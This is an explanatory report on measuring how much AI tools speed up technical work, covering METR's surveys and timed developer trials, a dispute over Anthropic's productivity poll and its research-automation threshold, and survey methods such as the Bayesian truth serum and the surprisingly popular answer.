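| Value, if value is √(documents × pull requests) | √32 ÷ √16 | 1.41x |
| Speed on the new tasks (four documents, eight pull requests) | 12 hours without AI ÷ 8 hours with it | 1.5x |

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models a person who divides limited time among tasks to produce as much value as possible. Under simple assumptions, the uplift in value always falls between the speedup on the tasks the person did before AI and the speedup on the tasks they do with it. The speedup on the old tasks understates the uplift because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The speedup on the new tasks overstates it because the person would not have chosen that mix of work without AI. The order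 can reverse if people misjudge how much AI helps with each task.

The gap between the three figures grows as AI speeds up some tasks more than others. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, while a document still takes an hour, the figures become 1.67x, 2.24x and 3x. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, an academic might spend a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI didn't speed up the rest of their work, their uplift in speed would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x, even if the website hardly mattered to their research.

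### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about both kinds of uplift. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but had used AI coding agents for only seven months.

The survey asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median uplifts in value from these three questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. A separate question about speed gave a median uplift of 3x, consistent with METR's expectation that the uplift in speed would exceed the uplift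 in value.

METR also asked respondents for one of the value estimates at three dates. The medians were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027, an increase of about half over the first year and a quarter over the second. Respondents estimated the first figure from memory and forecast the last, so the three figures aren't a measured trend. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecast for 2027 matches what they report then.

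The sample may not represent technical workers in general. METR found people through GitHub, university and conference directories, its own contacts and X. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR paid about 70% of participants, an average of $200 each. Response rates were much higher among METR's staff and their contacts, and the staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any subgroup.

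### Contradictions in the answers

The answers to two of the value questions should have been roughly reciprocal. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's value should also say that they would have produced about half that value in one month without AI. METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the two sets of answers, even though the same people answered both questions, unlike in a split sample.

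METR also expected higher answers to the question about copies. Four people working for a month usually achieve less than one person working for four months because they have to coordinate, so replacing the same help from AI should take more copies than months. The answers didn't clearly follow this pattern. Respondents may have ignored the need to coordinate, or they may have had a rough figure such as "about double" in mind and given it for any question about AI's value.

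To find unreliable answers, METR gave each respondent points for contradictions and signs of carelessness. A severe case earned the points for both the moderate and the severe level. These were the main checks on the numbers:

| Check | Moderate | Severe | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months and copies differ | By 3x | By 10x | 1 or 2 |
| Months and the reciprocal of the fraction differ | By 2x | By 4x | 1 or 2 |
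| Copies and the reciprocal of the fraction differ | By 3x | By 10x | 1 or 2 |
| Uplift in value falls between two of the three dates | By 1.1x | By 2x | 1 or 2 for each pair of dates |
| One answer implies that AI helps, another that it harms | 1.25x and 0.8x | 1.67x and 0.6x | 3 or 6 |
| Minimum shares of working time add up to too much | 150% | 300% | 1 or 2 |
| Pay the respondent would want for giving up AI exceeds salary | By 5x | By 20x | 1 or 2 |

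METR also gave three points to anyone who claimed more experience with AI agents than with AI coding tools in general, which is impossible because agents are one kind of tool. It gave two points to respondents who rated every activity identically and one to those who skipped certain questions.

METR removed respondents with more than five points, which left 349 of the original 359. It takes the 3% removal rate as a sign that the answers were broadly consistent, but the limit allowed large contradictions. For example, someone could say that last month's work would have taken eight months without AI, and also that they would have produced half as much value without it. The first answer implies an uplift of 8x and the second 2x, yet the contradiction adds only two points. The low removal rate therefore shows only that few people gave wildly contradictory answers.

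Only about a third of respondents had no flags. The most common problem was an impossible division of working time, which suggests inattention more than confusion about uplift. The next most common was an uplift in value that fell over time. That is odd when the tools are improving, but it isn't a contradiction, since someone might have moved to a job where AI helps less. METR says most of its main findings don't depend on where it sets the limit. However, the median for speed can change, and the forecast for 2027 rises somewhat under very strict limits.

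Another rough check was a question about how much pay respondents would give up to keep using AI. People who believe that AI doubles the value of their work should be willing to give up a lot, and the median answer was 29% of a month's salary. METR considers this weak evidence because it had to estimate salaries with a language model, some answers exceeded the respondent's estimated pay, and most of the extra value goes to employers.

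METR then examined the seven people who had reported an uplift of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two more because their descriptions of what AI could do didn't match its own impression of the tools. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this was better described as an increase in speed or quantity. It had too little information to judge the other two. All seven had given high figures more than once, so consistency between a person's answers didn't show that they were accurate.

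### What happened when METR timed people

Surveys can't show how much people misjudge their own uplift, because that requires timing them with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR study that did this between February and June 2025 with 16 developers, who had an average of five years' experience with the large open-source projects they worked on.

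Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The team randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, they could not inflate the results by switching to work that AI did quickly. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported the time themselves. Their AI tool was mostly Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

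The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast before starting that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts were even further off, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers thought AI had made them about 1.25x as fast (1 ÷ 0.80), but the measured figure was about 0.84x (1 ÷ 1.19).

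The trial shows that self-reports can be wrong even about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show that AI slowed programmers down in general. The developers worked on mature projects with high standards, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including some specific to this setting. The trial also predates the much more capable tools in use by the time of the 2026 survey.

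Survey respondents recalled a 1.3x uplift in value for March 2025, close to the 1.32x speedup implied by the trial developers' forecast of a 24% cut in time. METR takes this as a sign that the recollection matches what people believed in 2025. The trial's timed results were quite different, at least for experienced developers on familiar projects. So the survey's earliest figure may reflect a mistaken belief, and nobody knows whether people's judgement had improved by 2026.

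METR tried to measure how newer tools affect speed in a second trial, which began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are speedups of about 1.22x and 1.04x, and both intervals include zero effect.

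METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. As developers came to depend on AI, more of them refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without it. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that took two hours with AI but would take 20 hours without it, so the trial couldn't measure that tenfold speedup.

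Other changes made the second trial harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to work without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR still believes, based on interviews, that AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but the trial is only very weak evidence of how much more.

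As a cheaper alternative, METR analysed 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 of seven staff members working with Claude Code, a coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to do the same successful work without AI. Depending on the staff member, this estimate was between 1.5 and 13 times the time they actually spent. These figures cover only tasks that staff had chosen to do with the agent.

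METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real uplift. They cover only part of the working day. Someone who spends four hours coding with a 4x saving and four hours in meetings has an overall uplift of 2.5x. The figures also include work that hardly matters. In a sample of one employee's pull requests, nearly half the estimated time without AI was for work that the employee wouldn't otherwise have done. In an earlier staff survey at Anthropic, respondents said they wouldn't have done 27% of their AI-assisted work without AI. The language model also usually estimated longer times than people did. When METR asked several of the staff how much faster the agent had made them, every answer was below the figure from the transcripts.

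### From a staff poll to the pace of AI progress

Uplift matters for safety decisions mainly as evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI progress. Under Anthropic's safety framework, one sign that AI has crossed the threshold for automated research is that it roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. In April 2026, the company had to apply this test to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that Anthropic polled technical staff about their productivity compared with having no AI. METR describes this as a poll of 130 people on Slack. The geometric mean of the answers was about 4x.

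Anthropic argued that this was still far from the threshold. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas at scale, so making them more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. Anthropic estimated that progress was less than twice as fast as it would have been without AI, and that doubling it would take roughly ten times the uplift staff had reported, or about 40x. Anyone can check whether these three figures are consistent by choosing a model that links them and working through it.

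Ryan Greenblatt did so in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post on the blog of an AI safety research organisation. He began by separating four things that "4x" might mean:

- *Serial labour acceleration*: AI is as useful to the company as having everyone work four times faster at everything, with no AI.
- *Parallel labour acceleration*: AI is as useful as having four times as many similar staff, with no AI.
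- *Current work acceleration*: last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- *Fraction of work done by AI*: AI does three-quarters of the work, by some measure such as lines of code.

The first two measure value and resemble METR's questions about months and copies. Current work acceleration measures speed on the new tasks, so Cadillac tasks can inflate it. The fraction of work done by AI is a poor measure of either speed or value, because people may need a lot of time to direct and check what AI does.

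Greenblatt's formula uses serial labour acceleration. If the company's computing power stays the same,

research speed = uplift^0.55

The full formula also multiplies by computing power raised to 0.45. The two exponents add up to 1, so research goes four times faster if both labour and computing power increase fourfold. Research isn't the only source of progress, since larger training runs also improve models. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to research and a third to larger runs, which AI assistance leaves unchanged:

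progress = ⅔ × research speed + ⅓

An uplift in value of 4x multiplies research speed by 4^0.55, or about 2.14, and makes progress about 1.76 times as fast, which Greenblatt gives as 1.75x. To double progress, research has to go 2.5 times as fast, because ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2, and that takes an uplift in value of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3x. So if the staff's 4x were an uplift in value, Anthropic would have been much closer to its threshold than the 40x suggests.

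Anthropic's figures imply a much smaller exponent. If 40x is what it takes to make research 2.5 times faster, the exponent is log 2.5 ÷ log 40, or about 0.25. The phrase "roughly an order of magnitude" leaves some room, but even 20x or 80x would imply an exponent of only 0.31 or 0.21. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the choice makes a big difference:

| Exponent | Research speed at 4x uplift | Progress at 4x uplift | Uplift needed to double progress |
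|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (implied by Anthropic) | 1.41 | 1.28 | 39x |
| 0.30 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 21x |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's estimate) | 2.14 | 1.76 | 5.3x |
| 0.70 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 3.7x |

With an exponent of 0.70, a true uplift of 4x would already have more than doubled progress. According to Greenblatt, doubling progress would take an uplift of about 8x in the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.44 if research makes up two-thirds of progress.

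### What each side would have to defend

Anthropic could reject other parts of Greenblatt's model instead of accepting an exponent of 0.25. If the exponent is 0.55 but research contributes only about 15% of progress, doubling progress also takes a 40x speedup. Anthropic would then have to argue that larger training runs cause nearly all the improvement in its models. That would be awkward, because Anthropic attributed the unusually large gains in Mythos Preview to specific advances by human researchers.

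A more natural defence is that extra labour runs into a shortage of computing power. In Greenblatt's formula, each further doubling of uplift speeds up research by the same proportion. If researchers can't easily make up for scarce computing power, the later doublings should help less. A standard way to express this is

research speed = (0.55 × uplift^*r* + 0.45)^(1/*r*)

where a more negative *r* means a tighter bottleneck. With *r* = −0.8, an uplift of 4x makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling progress takes about 40x. Anthropic could therefore agree with Greenblatt about the effect of a small uplift and still need 40x to reach the threshold. Greenblatt prefers his simpler formula, but he vouches for it only for increases of less than about 30x, and 40x is outside that range.

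Anthropic also expects research to get harder as the easier discoveries run out, so that doubling the effort less than doubles the progress. Greenblatt deliberately leaves this out of his formula, which gives the effect on research effort at a single moment. If Anthropic's estimate covers a longer period, part of the disagreement may be about what "progress" means. The threshold's definition matters for the same reason. Anthropic describes it both as doubling the pace of AI progress and, roughly, as compressing two years of AI research and development into one. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling research speed alone takes an uplift of only 3.5x.

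Greenblatt's calculation depends on his exponent, his two-thirds share and the assumption that computing power isn't a tight bottleneck. He calls the exponent a rough estimate and says that other values would change the result considerably. The calculation shows that Anthropic's figures conflict with his model, but not that they conflict with each other. Anthropic published its conclusion without the model that produced it, so outsiders can't tell which assumption accounts for the difference.

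Greenblatt doesn't believe that staff had a 4x uplift in his sense. His own low-confidence guess was 1.55x, which his formula converts to progress about 1.18 times as fast, close to the 1.28 that Anthropic's figures imply. He and Anthropic roughly agree on how much AI was helping in April 2026, but they disagree about how close that was to the threshold. Greenblatt's 5.3x is about 3.4 times his 1.55x guess, whereas Anthropic's estimate requires a tenfold increase.

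### The poll may have measured speed

The simplest explanation for the conflict is that 4x isn't the quantity in Greenblatt's formula. An employee answering a short productivity poll will probably think of recent tasks and how long they would have taken by hand. That comparison gives the speedup on the new tasks, which tends to exceed the uplift in value. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys answered this way.

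METR's example of the engineer gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. If AI makes half of someone's work *g* times faster and she keeps dividing her time equally, her speed on the new tasks is (1 + *g*)/2 and her uplift in value is √*g*. A poll answer of 4x means *g* = 7 and an uplift in value of about 2.6x, while an answer of 40x means *g* = 79 and an uplift of only 8.9x. If doubling progress takes an uplift of 8.9x, the exponent is log 2.5 ÷ log 8.9, or about 0.42. This is well within Greenblatt's plausible range and close to the value for the AI Futures Project.

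The engineer is a simplified case, and Anthropic's staff may divide their time quite differently. But the calculation shows that a misunderstood question could explain most of the gap between 5.3x and 40x, even if the staff have no unusual beliefs about how research works. Greenblatt similarly says that the 40x figure would be fair enough if it means a future result of the same loosely worded poll, but that Anthropic should make this clear.

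Kwa (2026) estimated the uplift in value at Anthropic from the amount of code merged, rather than from staff's opinions of their own productivity. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If staff used to spend half their time coding, and AI helped only with code, the same kind of model gives an uplift in value of √8, or about 2.8x. This estimate barely changes if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

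The main weakness of this estimate is that eight times as many lines of code may not contain eight times as much useful work. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for similar tasks when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4x, and the uplift in value to around 2x. Some of the code may also be for Cadillac tasks, or for projects that staff took on because coding with AI is fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5x, and notes that others at METR disagree.

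This is close to the 2.6x that the poll would imply if staff were reporting speed, though the agreement is partly a coincidence, because the poll came before the second quarter ended and Anthropic's code output was growing quickly. In the first quarter, output was 5.8 times the earlier level, which gives an uplift in value of about 2.4x by the same formula. Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring what share of their time staff now spend coding and how much of the new code they would have written by hand.

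## How to tell shortcuts from private information

Suppose a developer asks an engineer for the chance that, by the end of next year, its next model will finish a month-long software project without help. An outsider who extends the published trend gets 40%, but the engineer says 70%. She may have watched an early version of the model finish a three-week project, and if so the developer should take her figure seriously. Or she may have typed 70% because it felt like the right number for "probably". Her answers to linked questions could be consistent either way, and nobody can score her forecast for another year.

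The size of the gap determines how strong her evidence would need to be. A probability of 40% means odds of 2 to 3, and 70% means odds of 7 to 3, which are 3.5 times as high. By Bayes' theorem, her evidence justifies moving from 40% to 70% only if it is 3.5 times as likely to appear when the model is going to succeed as when it isn't. A finished three-week project might be that strong, but a good mood in the office probably wouldn't be, because people can be just as cheerful about a model that later fails.

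### What each explanation predicts

If the engineer saw a model finish a long software project, her forecasts should be above the trend for long software projects but close to it for biology or a competitor's model. Colleagues who saw the same test should give similar figures, and those who didn't should stay nearer 40%. She should also be able to say what she saw and what she would have expected to see from a weaker model.

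A shortcut should look different on the same checks:

| Check | If she has private information | If she used a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Other questions | Only those her evidence bears on are above the trend | Unrelated questions are above it too |
| Access to evidence | Answers differ between staff with and without access | Access makes little difference |
| The numbers themselves | Spread across the scale | Bunched at round numbers or at a well-known public forecast |
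| A later date or a harder task | The probability changes by a sensible amount | It hardly changes |
| A request for reasons | She describes a specific observation | She repeats the figure or cites what everyone knows |

These predictions come from reasoning rather than experiments, and exceptions are easy to imagine. Well-informed people also round their answers, and articulate people can invent a reason afterwards. Some private information should affect many forecasts at once. If a researcher knows that a new training method improves everything, all her forecasts should rise. An analyst should therefore ask what kind of evidence the researcher has, and write down which answers it should affect, before looking at the rest of her forecasts.

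The check on dates and difficulty is the easiest to run because it doesn't require access to private information. Ryan Greenblatt raises a similar doubt, in a post for Redwood Research, about Anthropic's productivity poll, whose answers may have reflected a general feeling more than any definition of productivity.

### Prelec's Bayesian truth serum

Respondents may also shade their answers, for example because a high figure could delay a product. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, a way to reward honest answers that nobody can verify. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what percentage of the others will choose each option. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

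information score = log(actual share giving the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The predictions earn a separate score for accuracy, with the sum running over all the options:

prediction score = Σ actual share × log(predicted share / actual share)

The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The total is the prediction score plus the information score multiplied by a positive constant. In a large group, one person's answer barely affects the shares, so she can do no better than give her honest answer and her best prediction.

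It isn't obvious why the honest answer should be surprisingly common. The reason is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose all the staff agree beforehand that either 60% or 20% of them will privately judge a model dangerous, with equal chances. An engineer who judges it dangerous now thinks the 60% case has a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%, and expects half her colleagues to agree with her. A colleague who judges it safe puts the 60% case at one third and expects only 33% to say "dangerous". The information scores, using natural logarithms, are then:

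| Answer | If 60% judge it dangerous | If 20% do | Average expected by someone who judges it dangerous | Average expected by someone who judges it safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| "Safe" | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Both people expect to score better by telling the truth, and neither needs to know what the majority thinks.

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists the four assumptions the proof depends on. Everyone starts with the same beliefs (a common prior), and those beliefs treat all respondents alike (a symmetric prior). Given the true state of affairs, one person's opinion gives no further information about another's (conditional independence). Finally, the group is large. An office of 20 engineers who have lunch together would violate at least the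 last two assumptions.

Honesty is also only one possible equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that some dishonest equilibria give respondents scores at least as high. For example, if everyone swapped "dangerous" and "safe" in both their answers and their predictions, every score would stay the same. According to the same paper, researchers could use the serum's data to check whether respondents share a prior, but no study has reported doing so.

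The Bayesian truth serum nevertheless worked in experiments. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which were fake. Some participants were told that the top-scoring third of them would earn $25, while others had a one-in-three chance of $25 whatever they answered. People paid by score claimed to recognise fewer fakes but about as many real items. This held even when the experimenters offered 10 cents for every item a participant claimed to know. People paid by score also spent almost a minute longer on the questionnaire, which suggests the payments made them more careful.

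A developer could use fake items without the scoring, by asking staff which internal tests they have seen results from and including a test that doesn't exist. Anyone who claims to have seen its results probably has less private information than they suggest.

The serum is limited as a way to distinguish knowledge from shortcuts because it rewards people for saying what they believe, however they came to believe it. An engineer who copied 70% from a public forecast and sincerely accepts it is answering honestly. The scoring also requires categories, so a survey would have to replace percentages with bands such as "50% to 80%". *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes two conditions under which Prelec expected the advantage of honesty to shrink towards zero. The first is that people already know how common each opinion is, as they might after a published staff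 survey. The second is that people give the same answer for different reasons, as when one engineer has seen a test and another has copied a trend.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and two colleagues later used the same pair of questions to find the correct answer instead of rewarding honesty. Their rule is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If 30% of staff say "yes, this model can already carry out the attack" and staff predicted on average that 15% would, the rule gives yes, even though 70% said no.

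In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is the state's best-known city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than people predicted on average, which makes it "surprisingly popular".

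The predictions supply something that votes and confidence can't. Prelec and colleagues built two imaginary questions that look identical until one asks what respondents expect of each other. Their respondents are ideal Bayesians who differ only in the evidence they happened to receive:

| | "Philadelphia" question | "Columbia" question |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
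| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

An analyst who had only the first three rows could not tell the questions apart, and neither could one whose staff survey collected only probabilities. The survey could add a question about what respondents expect their colleagues to say. This may also help show whether the engineer's estimate reflects private information. She should expect most colleagues to give a lower figure if she knows her 70% is based on a test that few people saw. If she expects everyone to say 70%, her evidence is probably not private.

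Across 490 questions about state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and smallest for trivia, at 14%. On most of the trivia questions, respondents predicted a nearly even split, so the rule had little chance to overturn the majority.

The art study most closely resembles the problem of public forecasts. Professionals who didn't recognise a work usually guessed a low price, because expensive works are rare. That is sensible for one person, but a vote counts this common knowledge once for every voter. When a work was priced at $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, while the majority did so only 10% of the time. If most staff start from the same public trend, an average of their forecasts will lean towards it in the same way.

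Those questions all had answers that somebody could already know. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tried the rule on future events and compared it with FiveThirtyEight, a website that used statistical models:

| Events and forecasters | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular correct | FiveThirtyEight correct |
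|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Same games, top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US election races, all respondents | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Same races, self-rated experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| Same races, top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

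The rule beat the majority whenever the forecasters had proven knowledge of the subject, but only by a few events each time. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. The rule did worse among people who rated themselves as experts. A public statistical model beat every version, which is a reason for caution about discarding the trend because insiders disagree with it.

An earlier football study had seemed more encouraging until Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games”* corrected a coding error. The rule got 170 of 256 games right, not 174, which was slightly fewer than the majority of the same forecasters got right. In one game, respondents expected 20% to pick the Cleveland Browns and 22% did, so the rule chose the Browns, who lost. Among 20 engineers, each person accounts for five percentage points,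 so a single careless answer could overturn a consensus.

The rule has other weaknesses in a safety decision. Respondents who want a particular answer to win can predict dishonestly low support for it, which makes it look surprisingly popular. The economist Aurelien Baillon points out in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* that if respondents have no idea what others think and all predict an even split, the rule returns the majority's answer. The rule also finds the more likely answer but not its probability, so a developer that would add safeguards at a 10% risk learns little from knowing that "no" is more likely than "yes".

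### Bias, information and noise

A record of past forecasts makes the distinction much easier to draw. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divide a forecaster's performance into three components. They imagine that every event depends on a hidden total of evidence, *Z*, and happens if *Z* is above zero. The forecaster works from her own reading of that total, *F*. Then

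- bias = average of *F* − average of *Z*
- information = covariance of *F* and *Z*, the extent to which they rise and fall together
- noise = variance of *F* − covariance of *F* and *Z*

Private information therefore counts as information only if it makes a researcher's forecasts higher for events that go on to happen than for events that don't. Adding 30 percentage points to every forecast is bias. Variation unrelated to the outcome, such as variation from mood, rounding or irrelevant news, is noise.

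A simplified version with plain probabilities shows the difference. Suppose three engineers each forecast 20 events, of which eight happen, and the public trend gives each event a 40% chance. Ana says 70% every time. Ben and Cara each say 70% for ten events and 10% for the other ten. Seven of Ben's 70% events happen and one of his 10% events does, while Cara gets four in each group.

| Forecaster | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
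|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public trend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Ana | +0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

All three might answer 70% on the same question, but only Ben's answer deserves attention. Ana and Cara have the same Brier score, but an analyst can correct Ana's forecasts by subtracting 30 points and can recover nothing from Cara's.

The full model needs many resolved events. Satopää and colleagues call it "difficult, arguably impossible" to separate noise from bias in forecasts of a single event. They must also assume that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. A forecaster who knew about them would correct for them, and her forecasts would then look just like those of an unbiased person with less information.

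The model has changed how researchers explain good forecasting. Satopää and colleagues applied it to a four-year series of geopolitical tournaments in which training, teamwork and the selection of talented forecasters had all improved accuracy. Each helped mostly by reducing noise, even the training, which was designed to reduce bias. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging also works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets extract more information as well. An average of staff forecasts may therefore be less noisy than one engineer's forecast but include little of what only she knows.

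### Forecasts that change over time

Developers can also ask the same question every month. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that compares how much the forecasts in such a series move to how much their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes. Uncertainty at probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian whose starting beliefs are right, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

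The proof takes a few lines. Let *p* be today's forecast and *p*′ next month's. A Bayesian can't expect her forecast to rise or fall, so the average of *p*′ is *p*. It follows that

average of (*p*′ − *p*)² = average of *p*′² − *p*²

The expected reduction in uncertainty is *p* − *p*² minus the average of *p*′ − *p*′². The terms *p* and *p*′ cancel on average, which leaves the same expression. The equality holds for every step, so it also holds for a whole series.

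Suppose the engineer's monthly forecasts are 0.30, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.65. Then

movement = 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.30² = 0.2425

reduction in uncertainty = 0.30 × 0.70 − 0.65 × 0.35 = −0.0175

Her forecasts moved a lot, yet she ended slightly more uncertain than she began. We would expect this pattern from someone who overreacts to each week's news.

But a perfectly rational person could produce the same series. Her first piece of news might either rule the event out or raise its probability to 60%, each with a chance of one half. From 60%, the second might either make the event certain or lower its probability to 35%. From 35%, the third might either rule the event out or raise its probability to 65%. With the chances that Bayes' theorem requires, her forecast would go to 60%, then 35%, then 65% about one time in six. The equality holds only on average, so an analyst needs many series, ideally on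 unrelated questions. Twenty engineers' forecasts of the same event are a poor substitute, because the same news moves them all.

The test can also take a long time to detect some shortcuts. Ana's constant 70% passes until the events resolve, because neither her forecast nor her uncertainty changes. If the analyst adds the outcome as a final forecast of 0% or 100%, and 40% of the events happen, her average movement is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.7², or 0.33, against a reduction in uncertainty of 0.21, which shows that something is wrong. The test can't show whether good forecasts came from private or public evidence, but the dates when they changed may help. A forecast that jumps the week after an internal test and stays there is easier to attribute to private evidence than one that jumps after a widely shared blog post.

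### Colleagues who copy one another

Agreement between staff should be more reassuring when they have separate evidence than when they copied each other. Suppose three engineers each answer 70% in a survey. In one case, each saw a different piece of evidence that moved her forecast from 40% to 70%. If those pieces are independent given the outcome, each multiplies the odds by 3.5, and together they raise the probability to about 97%. If instead one engineer saw evidence and the other two copied her, the survey answers are the same, but the right figure is still 70%.

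Copying also reduces how much a larger sample helps. When the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *r*, their average is about as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent forecasters. With 20 engineers and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two people.

Deferring to a better-informed colleague is often sensible, but a single answer mixes what people know with what they have heard. A survey can separate these by asking for two numbers. The respondent first gives her own impression, based only on evidence she has examined. After hearing colleagues' forecasts and reasons, she gives her overall view. People can't completely forget what their colleagues believe, so the survey should collect the first number privately and before any meeting. Similarly, Lee and colleagues thought the ideal test of the surprisingly popular rule on football pundits would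 use experts who hadn't seen each other's predictions.

The two numbers can differ a lot. Suppose our engineer's own impression is 70% and four colleagues who know only the public trend say 40%, for an average of 46%. After hearing her argument, the colleagues move to 60%, which raises the average to 62%. If her evidence is as good as she thinks, everyone should say 70%, and if she misread the test, everyone should return to 40%, so neither average is right. But the first set of answers shows that one person's evidence caused the whole change, so the developer can examine that evidence. With only the second set, it would look as if five people had reached similar views independently.

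### Why METR's own staff reported the smallest gains

METR's survey of AI uplift offers a real case to try these methods on. Its own staff reported lower uplift in value than any other subgroup, and METR suggests four explanations:

| Explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Staff know METR found that people overestimate their uplift, and correct for it | When METR measures the gains, staff estimates are closer to the truth than other people's |
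| Staff give that finding too much weight | Staff estimates are below the measured gains |
| Staff do different kinds of work | The gap shrinks when METR compares them with people who divide their time in the same way |
| Staff are less able to switch to work that AI helps with most | They save as much time on a given task as others do, but their mix of tasks has changed less |

METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff know about the overestimates and correct for them. Its list of explanations isn't meant to be complete, and the low response rate among strangers suggests that enthusiasts may be over-represented among the strangers who replied but not among METR's staff. Comparing both groups with METR's professional contacts, who also replied readily but don't work there, would help to check this.

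The finding about overestimates is public, so staff who rely on it don't have private information. METR could show a random half of outside respondents a short summary of its 2025 trial before asking about uplift. If that half's answers fell to about the level of its staff's, awareness of the trial would be enough to explain the gap. METR would still have to measure actual gains to tell whether the lower answers were more accurate or an overcorrection. That would require people to work without AI, which its second trial showed has become hard to arrange. Timing people would also measure only their speed, and the gap is in estimates of value.

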